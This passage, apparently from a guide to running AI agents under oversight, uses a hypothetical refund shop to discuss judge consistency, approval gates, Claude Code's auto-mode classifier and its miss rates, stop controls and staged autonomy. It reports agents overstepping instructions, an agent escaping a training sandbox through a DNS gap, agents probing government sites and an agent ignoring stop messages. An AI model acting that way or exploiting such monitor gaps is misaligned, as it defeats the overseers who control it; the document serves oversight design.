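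Fixing the judge's version and setting its temperature to zero does not always make its verdicts reproducible. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, did both for four models and had each one judge the same chatbot answers ten times. The share of verdicts that changed between runs ranged from 0.13 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In pilot tests, the share was 3 to 8 per cent overall but 30 to 38 per cent on close calls. The models were rating answers rather than guarding an agent, but some of a guardrail's decisions will also be close calls.

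Some judges are more consistent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 assessed each of 774 agent runs eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91.1 per cent of them. Most of the disagreements again concerned a fine distinction between an agent that falsely claimed to have finished its review and one that merely failed to mention that the review was incomplete.

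*MetaPermit* (2026) tests MiniMax-M2.7 as a guardrail. The model judged 50 authorisation requests 20 times each and gave the same verdict every time for only 16 of them. On average, 87 per cent of the verdicts on a request matched the most common one. If that rate had applied to every request, only about three would have had unanimous verdicts (0.87²⁰ ≈ 0.06), so the disagreement must have been concentrated in some of the requests.

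*MetaPermit* also offers a partial remedy. The model describes the request by filling in a set of attributes, and a fixed policy turns these into a verdict. The attributes were identical in all 20 runs for only three requests, but the verdict was identical for 21 requests, because the policy often gave the same answer for slightly different descriptions. The improvement from 16 to 21 is modest, but the design is easy to copy. The shop could ask the judge only whether the customer's message describes damage, and let code apply the rest of the refund policy.

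Irrelevant changes to a policy document can affect a model's verdicts too. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), adding details such as version numbers and notes from a review committee changed 2.5 to 10.5 per cent of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Rules in code are less sensitive to wording. *MetaAct* reworded the agent's goals in four ways without changing their meaning, and its compiled rules made the same decisions on all 715 recorded actions.

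Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts can make a judge more consistent, but it requires more calls to the model. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) estimates that a majority needs 11 votes on average to have a 95 per cent chance of matching the verdict from 50 votes. If the shop had a judge check one payment for each of its 1,000 monthly requests, 11 votes per payment would require 11,000 calls a month.

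A judge can reach the same verdict each time but give different reasons for it. In *The Stability Trap* (2026), judges that checked whether instructions had been followed gave the same verdict more than 99 per cent of the time, but the evidence they cited varied widely. This would be a problem for an auditor who wants to know why a customer didn't get a refund, whereas a rule in code can give the same reason each time.

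### Limits that end runs early

Retry and step limits stop an agent from repeating a failed action forever. They also add a way for runs to differ, because only some runs reach the limit.

*ARIA* (Azevedo, Lima and Faria, 2026) describes a system that tests a car's infotainment screens and menus. One agent chooses an action, a second finds the right button, a third checks that choice, and a fourth decides whether the infotainment system responded correctly. A test ends with an error if it takes more than ten steps or if the second agent uses up its five retries.

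The researchers ran six tests five times each:

| Test | Reported working | Reported faulty | Ended with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status bar | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bluetooth switch | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| System settings | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| App search | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Wi-Fi access point | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Language selection (really faulty) | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Six of the 30 runs failed to give the right answer. Four ended at a limit, and two reported a fault that didn't exist. Runs of the Wi-Fi test reached conflicting verdicts, although Azevedo and colleagues write that no runs did. Even so, most of the variation came from runs that ended early. The tests with the most steps varied most, probably because they gave the agents more chances to reach a limit.

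Ending early can be better than finishing with a wrong answer. In a larger comparison of 30 tests, the researchers tried a single agent that did all four jobs. On the first attempt it reached a verdict every time but reported 18 faults that didn't exist. The four-agent system reported ten false faults and ended eight tests with an error. A person can see that a test that ended with an error needs another look, but an engineer may spend hours investigating a false fault. Two of the eight tests that ended early involved real faults, so someone still has to check such tests.

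The choice of limit affects how often this happens. If each attempt has a chance *s* of passing the guardrail and the attempts are independent, a limit of *n* attempts ends a run with probability

(1 − *s*)ⁿ

When *s* is 0.7, a limit of three attempts ends the run for 27 of the shop's 1,000 requests, and a limit of five ends it for about two. In practice, attempts often aren't independent. An agent that has misunderstood the order may keep making the same invalid call, as *ARIA*'s second agent did when it repeatedly chose buttons that the third agent rejected. More retries would then cost more without helping.

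Judges and retry limits can also together stop a good run. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) gave an agent 45 ordinary computer tasks with a hidden hazard, such as clearing the YouTube history from a browser that also held history the user wanted to keep. A model-based guardrail checked each action, and the run ended if the guardrail rejected the agent's first proposal and two revisions.

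Without the guardrail, the agent finished 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With it, 28 were still safe, 15 were unsafe and two ended early, one of which the agent had finished safely without the guardrail. These changes are small enough to be ordinary variation between runs, so the guardrail may have had almost no effect. In a separate test, the guardrail had correctly classified 79.9 per cent of 324 individual actions, but only half of the 58 from tasks with hidden hazards, which the agent also had trouble with.

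As with timeouts, the shop should separately count runs that end at a limit, or a strict guardrail may make the agent look unreliable. It should also check where those runs stop. If a step limit ends a run after the refund but before the email, the customer gets $40 without an explanation, and a clerk who sees only "error" might pay again. The harness should give the clerk the full trajectory, including rejected calls and any payment already made.

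## When a person should approve an action

An approval gate, a point at which an action waits for a person's consent, prevents harm only if that person notices that something is wrong. A clerk who has to approve every refund sees the same question all day and may stop reading. If the agent sends the clerk a refund only when it reaches a retry limit, the case is unusual and the clerk has a reason to read it.

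### How an approval gate works

Suppose the hypothetical shop's agent wants to refund $400 for an espresso machine, and the shop requires approval for refunds above $150.

1. The model requests the refund, and the harness compares the request with the shop's rules.
2. The amount is above $150, so the harness holds the call and shows it to a clerk.
3. If the clerk approves, the harness runs exactly that call.
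4. If the clerk rejects it, the harness returns the refusal to the model as the result of the tool call. The model can then propose a smaller refund or end the run.
5. If nobody answers in time, the harness should treat the silence as a refusal.

The harness should enforce the approval requirement, because a line in the task brief telling the agent to wait can't by itself stop the agent from acting. In Claude Code, the software rather than the model enforces the permission rules, according to Anthropic's documentation.

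As in the earlier threshold formula, a gate is worth more when the reviewer catches more errors. At the shop's invented error rate of 2 per cent, two of the 100 refunds above $150 each month are wrong. A clerk who catches half of the wrong refunds stops one a month, while a clerk who catches a tenth stops one every five months.

The share of requests a clerk approves doesn't measure the catch rate. A clerk who approves 98 out of 100 may have rejected the two wrong refunds or two correct ones. To measure the catch rate, someone has to know in advance which requests are wrong.

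### Approval fatigue

The largest body of evidence on approvals comes from Claude Code. In manual mode, it asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts but reject 39 per cent of the whole plans Claude presents for approval.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. The two rates are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. A user may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

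Many users also turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have used a mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. If an agent asks for approval too often, users may therefore stop checking its actions.

### The test with 1,053 testers

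To measure the catch rate directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, but never ran the command.

The testers blocked it 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a second model that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The published counts also show how far the two overlapped:

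| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, about 5 per cent. Having both the classifier and a person check every command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 per cent, the classifier's rate alone, to 89.6 per cent.

The testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people at different points. Fatigue is the more obvious explanation for the fall, but some of it could reflect differences between the testers who had longer sessions and those who had shorter ones.

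The comparison covers only dangerous commands. A classifier that blocked everything would score 100 per cent on it and be useless, so the rate of false alarms matters as well.

### How the classifier decides

This arrangement is called "auto mode" in Claude Code. It became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and Anthropic announced in October that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

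Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. Riskier ones go to the classifier, which works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons through the same information and can release it. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees, 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data:

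| | False alarms, ordinary calls | Misses, real cases | Misses, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged, so it removes false alarms but also causes more misses. The 17 per cent figure is based on so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

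The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to approve a bad action, and the tool results, which might contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic left both in, the classifier did worse on cases where Claude had overstepped. When Anthropic also removed the user's messages, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

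The current rules, which Anthropic sets out in the configuration guide, apply in this order:

1. A "hard deny" rule blocks an action even if the user asks for it.
2. A "soft deny" rule blocks other destructive actions.
3. A listed exception can lift a soft block.
4. The user can also lift a soft block by describing the exact action. "Force-push this branch" permits Claude to overwrite that branch's history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

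Hard denies cover sending code or secrets to an outside destination. The classifier is designed never to approve this, so a user who wants it has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own hard denies.

It is hard to tell whether a user has agreed to an action. In one case in Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier should block this because the job could belong to someone else. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had agreed to.

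After a block, Claude receives the refusal and usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. The session returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If no person is connected, the software ends the run, so these limits can add variation between runs, like the retry limits described earlier. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

### How far to trust these results

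The maker tested its own product and has a commercial interest in longer unattended sessions, but it published the classifier's misses and its blind study design was sound. The testers worked in a test environment, where a wrong click could not destroy their own code. A developer looking after a live database would probably read more carefully, though nobody knows how much more. The 13.6 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that people can overlook an obvious danger in a stream of prompts, but weaker evidence of how often they do so at work.

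Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of sessions in auto mode.

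However, flagged sessions are not a random sample. Suppose the safety system flagged one in 100 automatic sessions but only one in 300 manual ones (invented figures). Serious unrequested harm would then appear in 0.024 per cent of all automatic sessions and 0.021 per cent of all manual ones, and automatic mode's apparent advantage would vanish. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have had riskier work.

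Outside firms did some of the testing. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But the average success rate was only 0.09 per cent even with permission checks bypassed, so most of the resistance came from the models, and the result is weak evidence of how well the classifier works.

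An independent evaluation found much higher error rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks that deliberately left unclear how much the user had authorised. The system as a whole missed 81.0 per cent of the dangerous actions. Among the actions the classifier judged, it missed 70.3 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 31.9 per cent of the safe ones.

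Ji and colleagues attribute the gap from Anthropic's 17 per cent to the different workload. Their test also dates from April 2026, before the later improvements, and had no human reviewers for comparison. Still, it suggests that a person is most useful when a request is ambiguous. The user knows what they meant and the classifier can only infer it, so asking the user can supply information that more checking would not.

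In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But Willison notes that the classifier still missed 11 per cent of the planted commands, and wants more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm if an attacker took control. A better reviewer is therefore no reason for the shop to restore the tools it has taken away from the agent.

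### What a low catch rate does to the $150 threshold

The shop set its threshold on the assumption that clerks catch half of the agent's errors. If they caught only 13.6 per cent, like the testers, the same formula would give

$1.50 / (0.02 × 0.136) ≈ $550

At the 5 per cent rate that the testers reached after 50 prompts, the approval threshold would be $1,500. Keeping the threshold at $150 would cost the shop $150 a month in reviews and prevent only about $82 in losses.

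These figures are illustrative, because Anthropic measured the rate on shell commands. A clerk who compares a photograph of an espresso machine with the customer's complaint is doing a different job, and sees about five requests a working day instead of dozens in a session. The shop should measure its own rate before it changes the threshold. Each month, it could mix ten fake requests with known errors into the clerks' queue, with the payment tool disconnected for those orders. After five months it would have 50 results, enough to estimate a catch rate near 50 per cent to within about 14 points. The clerks should know that the tests happen, but not which requests are fake.

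Like a model-based judge, a human reviewer can make runs differ. If the agent proposes the same wrong refund in every run and a clerk catches it half the time, two runs will end differently half the time. The log should record who approved what, so that a tester can tell a change in the agent from a change in the reviewer.

### Approvals that people will read

**A person can approve a whole plan instead of single steps.** In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a proposal, and normally can't edit the source code until the user approves. The user can edit the plan, ask for changes, or approve it and choose whether to review each edit. The refund agent could likewise read everything first, then propose the refund and the email together, so the clerk makes one decision instead of two.

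The harness then has to hold the agent to the approved plan. If the clerk approves a $400 refund for one espresso machine, a call to refund two should need a new approval. The harness should also recheck the order just before paying, in case another clerk has already refunded it. It is still uncertain how well people catch errors in plans, because Anthropic's testers saw the planted command in a permission prompt rather than a plan, and one bad step could be easy to miss among many good ones in a long plan.

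**Approval prompts should be rare.** The shop's settings already limit them to refunds above $150. Similarly, a Claude Code user can add a rule so that certain commands always need a person's approval while the classifier handles the rest.

**Show the consequence.** The same refund can produce two very different prompts:

| Easy to approve without thinking | Shows what will happen |
|---|---|
| Allow "issue refund" (item 2, quantity 1)? | Pay the customer $400 for one espresso machine, delivered 12 days ago. The customer wrote: "The lid is scratched." The shop can't recover the money once it is sent. |

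The second prompt lets the clerk see that $400 may be too much for a scratched lid. Software should fill in the amount and date from the order record and copy the customer's words exactly, because an agent that writes the summary may repeat its own misunderstanding. Anthropic likewise tells users who review a blocked action to judge the command itself, not its description, which the agent or the tool wrote.

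**Human approval is best reserved for irreversible actions.** Anthropic promotes automatic approval but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If the shop holds most refunds for a day, as suggested earlier, a person needs to approve in advance only the payments that go out immediately and are large enough to hurt the business. The daily cap should still apply to these payments, because the reviewer may miss most errors.

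### Stopping a task that is already running

A person can approve very few of an agent's actions and still be able to stop all of its work. A stop control requires no attention while the work goes well, so it does not cause approval fatigue.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct of September 2026 says its models must never resist correction or shutdown, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). The second rule addresses the concern that an agent may go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) adds that a model may not widen the goals its operator has set, and that any sub-agents it delegates to must also honour a shutdown. Microsoft opened the draft to six weeks of public comment and plans to use a revised version to guide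 its models from 2027.

In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for an "emergency brake" that would let an authorised person pause or shut down any model mid-task. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports that Nadella wants the controls on what a model can reach and do to sit outside the model. Nadella also argued that no model should check its own work. Anthropic's classifier runs separately from the agent, but by default it is also a Claude model, so the two may overlook the same problem.

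The OpenClaw incident described earlier shows why the brake should sit outside the model. The user's messages telling the agent to stop were only more text for the model to read. The shop's stop button should therefore act on the software:

1. The harness makes no further calls to the model or to any tool.
2. It cancels the refund tool's credential, so that calls already in the queue fail.
3. It does the same for any other agents working on the task.
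4. It gives the clerk a list of what the agent has finished and what it has left half done, such as a refund without an email.

The shop should test the button on a practice account, including in the middle of a payment.

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, and someone has to notice the problem first. Suppose a faulty agent issues a mistaken $50 refund every minute. If a clerk notices after half an hour, the shop has lost $1,500. If it happens overnight, the agent will reach the daily cap in 100 minutes. The harness could pause the agent when it issues far more refunds in an hour than usual, and ask a clerk whether to continue. That prompt would be rare, and the clerk would have good reason to read it.

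## Widening and withdrawing autonomy as evidence builds up

The shop has to decide how much freedom to give a new agent, and how much to give back to one it stopped because of a fault. The shop's settings let the agent pay refunds of up to $150 on its own, but they are based on an assumed error rate of 2 per cent, and on the first day nobody knows whether that is right. The shop should therefore treat those settings as a goal and reach them in stages.

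### A procedure for the refund agent

1. Start narrow. At first the agent only drafts a decision on each request, and a clerk decides the same request without seeing the draft.
2. Log every run, including timeouts and rejected calls, along with the versions of the model, prompt, tools and policy.
3. Set the promotion test in advance: how many decisions it covers, how many errors it allows and who judges them.
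4. Widen one kind of action at a time, for example refunds up to $50 and later refunds up to $150. If errors rise, the shop knows which change to reverse.
5. Define what triggers a step back, and have software carry it out.

The third step prevents the shop from changing the passing standard partway through. Suppose the shop requires 50 correct decisions in a row and restarts the count after every error. An agent that fails 5 per cent of the time will reach 50 after about 240 decisions on average, or roughly a week's requests.

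*The Agentic Company OS* (2026) describes a similar ladder with four levels. The agent first drafts actions, then acts with approval, then acts while a person checks a sample, and finally acts freely with audits afterwards. Each skill has its own level, so a sales agent might assess new leads freely but only draft contract terms. Refunds above a threshold always need approval, however well the agent has performed elsewhere. The agent cannot change its own level, and every level change is logged.

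That design doesn't specify how results should move a skill up or down. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes promoting a skill only with evidence of competence at it and a person's recorded authorisation, but demoting it automatically when quality falls. This suits refunds, because an unnecessary demotion takes up some of the clerks' time, while a premature promotion can lose money that the shop can't recover.

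Another approach combines everything into one score. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) simulates agents whose authority depends on

0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

With trust and stability both at 0.9, raising the risk from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the score only from 0.70 to 0.54. A good record can therefore offset much of an action's risk, whereas a fixed approval gate on large refunds would apply regardless of the agent's record. The weights are design choices that nobody has calibrated on real agents.

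### Malik's system at Microsoft

Malik (2026), in *Progressive Crystallization*, describes promotion and demotion in a working system. At Microsoft's Azure cloud network, agents help to resolve tens of thousands of incidents a month. The system keeps playbooks, which are procedures for particular kinds of incident, and each playbook has one of three types:

| | Agent-led | Hybrid | Deterministic |
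|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the steps | The model, within a set scope | Fixed in advance | Fixed in advance |
| What the model does | Investigates and proposes changes | Interprets, classifies or summarises at certain steps | Nothing |
| What limits the damage | A person approves every change | Software checks the form of every action | Engineers can check the logic before it runs |
| Reproducibility | About 50% | About 90% | 100% |
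| Tokens per run | 10,000 to 50,000 | 1,000 to 5,000 | 0 |

A new kind of incident always starts as agent-led. When the agent resolves one, software turns the trajectory into a template. It lists the tool calls in order, identifies the conditions behind each branch, and replaces details such as device names and times with variables. The playbook can then earn two promotions, for which the default requirements are:

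- **Agent-led to hybrid:** at least 10 successful runs, no safety violations, the same sequence of actions in at least 90 per cent of runs, a pass on all the automatically generated tests, and no recent case of a person overriding the agent.
- **Hybrid to deterministic:** at least 50 successful hybrid runs, at least 99 per cent consistency in the model's classifications, a fixed rule that covers every variation seen in the inputs, a pass on all the tests without the model, and human review of the logic.

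The system automatically demotes a playbook that fails to run, violates a safety rule or fails a test. In one case, a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, and a deterministic playbook could no longer read it. The system moved the playbook back to hybrid so that the model could interpret the new format, then promoted it again after a series of clean runs.

That fault was easy to detect because the playbook stopped working. Suppose the shop's courier switches its dates from day/month to month/day. A fixed rule will fail on 09/25, since there is no 25th month, but it will read 03/04 as 3 April when it now means 4 March. The shop could refund orders that are a month too old, and no error message would appear.

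In Malik's system, the more consistently the model resolves a kind of incident, the less discretion it has the next time, until fixed steps replace it entirely. As this happens, the system as a whole needs less supervision. People had to approve the agent's changes because it might choose different steps each time, but an engineer can review fixed steps once, before anyone uses them.

The shop's fixed workflow, where code checks the date and the model assesses the damage, would count as hybrid and would probably stay hybrid.

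### What changed in eight months

At launch, agents led essentially all of the Microsoft system's runs. Eight months later, about 45 per cent of runs were deterministic, 30 per cent hybrid and 25 per cent agent-led. The cost per incident had fallen by more than 70 per cent while the number of incidents had roughly doubled, so the total cost had fallen by at least about 40 per cent.

The new mix of playbooks could explain a saving of this size. By Malik's figures, a hybrid run uses about a tenth as many tokens as an agent-led one. The average incident would then use 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.28 of the original tokens, a fall of 72 per cent.

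However, as Malik acknowledges, the figures come from one organisation and there was no control group. Models may have become cheaper over those eight months, or the additional incidents may have been easier, and either would also reduce the cost per incident. The savings would be smaller where most incidents are new.

The same caution applies to quality. The system resolved over 90 per cent of common kinds of incident without a person, and its rate of mistaken repairs stayed below 5 per cent, with no effect that customers could see. Malik argues that each promotion preserves or improves safety, because fixed logic is easier to reproduce and check. But a playbook built from a wrong diagnosis will repeat it every time. The automatic tests may not catch the error, because the software generates them from the same runs. Malik warns that the system can promote a playbook too early, after too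 few cases, which is one reason for the human review.

### What 10, 50 and 300 clean runs prove

Suppose an agent fails with probability *f*, independently on each run. The chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

An agent that fails more often than this would have less than a one-in-20 chance of a clean record. The last column uses 100 requests a month above $150, an invented figure for the shop.

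| Runs with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that an agent with a 5% failure rate passes | Time to collect, above $150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 60% | 3 days |
| 50 | 5.8% | 8% | 2 weeks |
| 300 | 1.0% | Almost zero | 3 months |

Ten clean runs are therefore compatible with an agent that fails a quarter of the time. The bound on the failure rate could be even higher for Malik's playbooks, because the published criteria count successful runs without limiting ordinary failures between them. Requiring matching sequences isn't a strict test with so few runs either, since an agent that follows its usual sequence only 80 per cent of the time has a 38 per cent chance of doing so in at least nine runs out of ten.

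These thresholds are more defensible in Malik's system than they would be for refunds, because promotion in that system takes choices away from the model and a person reviews the final logic. Ten clean runs would be a poor reason to let an agent pay refunds on its own.

For refunds up to $150, the shop needs evidence that the error rate is at most 2 per cent. This takes 149 decisions without an error, or about five days of requests. But an agent with a true error rate of 1 per cent, which is good enough, would pass this test only 22 per cent of the time. The same agent would pass a larger test, which allows up to ten errors in 850 decisions, about 75 per cent of the time. The larger test supports about the same limit on the error rate but would take about four weeks.

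Rare disasters are much harder to rule out. Bounding their rate at 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 clean runs, or about two and a half years of requests above $150. The daily cap should therefore stay in place however good the record becomes.

The bound also depends on someone noticing the failures. If clerks approve the agent's drafts instead of deciding separately, and they catch half of its errors, 300 approvals without a correction give a bound of 2 per cent instead of 1. If they caught 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did, the bound would be 7.3 per cent.

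### When an old record stops counting

A record is evidence about future runs only if those runs resemble past ones. A new model version may make different mistakes, even if it is better on average. The shop could first run the new version on its recorded requests, then have it draft decisions on new requests until it passes the promotion test. The recorded requests show whether the new version can still handle familiar cases, but they provide little evidence about cases the shop has never seen.

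Inputs change too, sometimes because of the promotion itself. Once the shop stops reviewing refunds below $150, dishonest customers may notice and start making claims for $149. The record from the months when clerks checked everything contains few such claims, so it doesn't show how the agent would handle them. Fifty near-identical kettle complaints are also weaker evidence than 50 varied requests, because the agent may get them all right for the same reason.

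*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that current evidence may no longer justify letting an agent use its access, even if the agent is capable and the access is legitimate. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes permissions that last only as long as the agent meets the required measures of trust. If its reputation score dropped suddenly or it behaved suspiciously, software would cancel its credentials and any it had passed on to other agents.

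The shop's rules for stepping back might be as follows (the details are invented):

| Trigger | Automatic response | What restores the autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more errors in a monthly sample of 45 small refund decisions | Clerks approve every refund | Passing the 850-decision test again |
| A new version of the model, prompt or tools | The agent only drafts decisions | Passing on old requests and then on new ones |
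| A new product line | Clerks decide those requests | A separate record for those products |
| A payment to the wrong customer | The harness cancels the refund credential | A person finds and fixes the cause |

The first trigger requires three errors because one or two can easily be chance. A sample of 45 will contain three or more errors about 6 per cent of the time if the error rate stays at 2 per cent, and 84 per cent of the time if the rate rises to 10 per cent. Both figures hold only if the clerk who checks the sample finds every error.

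Withdrawing autonomy also requires staff to review the agent's work. Reviewing all 900 small requests would cost $1,350 a month at $1.50 each, and the clerks would need to remember how to decide them.

### How users widen autonomy in practice

Individual users rarely have a formal test for when to give an agent more autonomy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models to see how much autonomy people gave them. At the time, Claude Code still required users to approve each action by default.

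The study measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, possibly because the number of users doubled and people returned to more tightly defined tasks after the holidays.

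Users also gave Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted it more often too, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

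The Decoder, a technology news site, read the result less favourably, saying that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The interruption rate nearly doubled, but about 91 per cent of turns still went uninterrupted. Neither reading shows whether users interrupted at the right moments. The comparison may also partly reflect who keeps using the agent, since people who distrust it may give up long before their 750th session.

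The wider data offer limited reassurance. In Claude's own classification of tool calls made through Anthropic's general programming interface, about 73 per cent appeared to have some human involvement and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. The refund agent would still take irreversible actions, because Anthropic's example of one is an email to a customer.

### Does a capable model deserve more freedom?

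Anthropic thinks models could handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests better models were not the only cause. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also cites METR, an AI evaluation organisation, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

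Malik, by contrast, would not give a more capable model extra autonomy until it has a track record on the particular kind of work. METR's estimate uses a 50 per cent success rate, which may be useful to a programmer who can discard bad attempts, but a shop could not let an agent pay refunds if it got only half of them right. Anthropic cautions that METR's tests had no real-world consequences and that their task lengths are not directly comparable with its own data. Longer turns are evidence that people gave the agent more freedom, but not that its work was correct.

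The shop can test its own agent without deciding which view is right in general. If the agent passes the 850-decision test, the shop has been reviewing small refunds unnecessarily and should stop. The shop risks only a modest number of unnecessary reviews while it runs the test. If there is an overhang, many agents would pass such tests once someone ran them.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

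OpenAI withdrew autonomy on a much larger scale after an incident on 20 September 2026. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes an agent in training that was supposed to search an offline copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, and reached a public chatbot.

OpenAI had a safety case for the training, which is a structured, evidence-based argument about its risks. It rested on two assumptions, that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. When the first assumption proved false, OpenAI stopped the run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and tested the system further.

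The pause covered far more than the run that went wrong. This was reasonable if other runs relied on the same network restrictions, because a clean record in those runs would show only that their agents had not found the gap. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was OpenAI's second halt in three months and that the company expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

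OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but gave the models less freedom. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company barred internet access while training its most advanced models. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), a Chinese news report, the ban will last until OpenAI considers its safeguards sufficient. OpenAI had kept a few outside connections for purposes such as logging and authentication. AI agents it assigned to look for weaknesses found that almost all of these services offered some limited route to the internet.

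OpenAI passed its own checks, but on 22 October METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal system.

OpenAI has also made its conditions for continuing more formal. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out different safeguards for each stage of a model's life: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use it, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

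The refund agent, too, may need a narrower action space when the shop puts it back into use. If it has paid the wrong customer, the shop could correct the prompt and test it again, but even after 300 clean runs the failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. A credential that can pay only the customer on the order would prevent that mistake from the first run onward.
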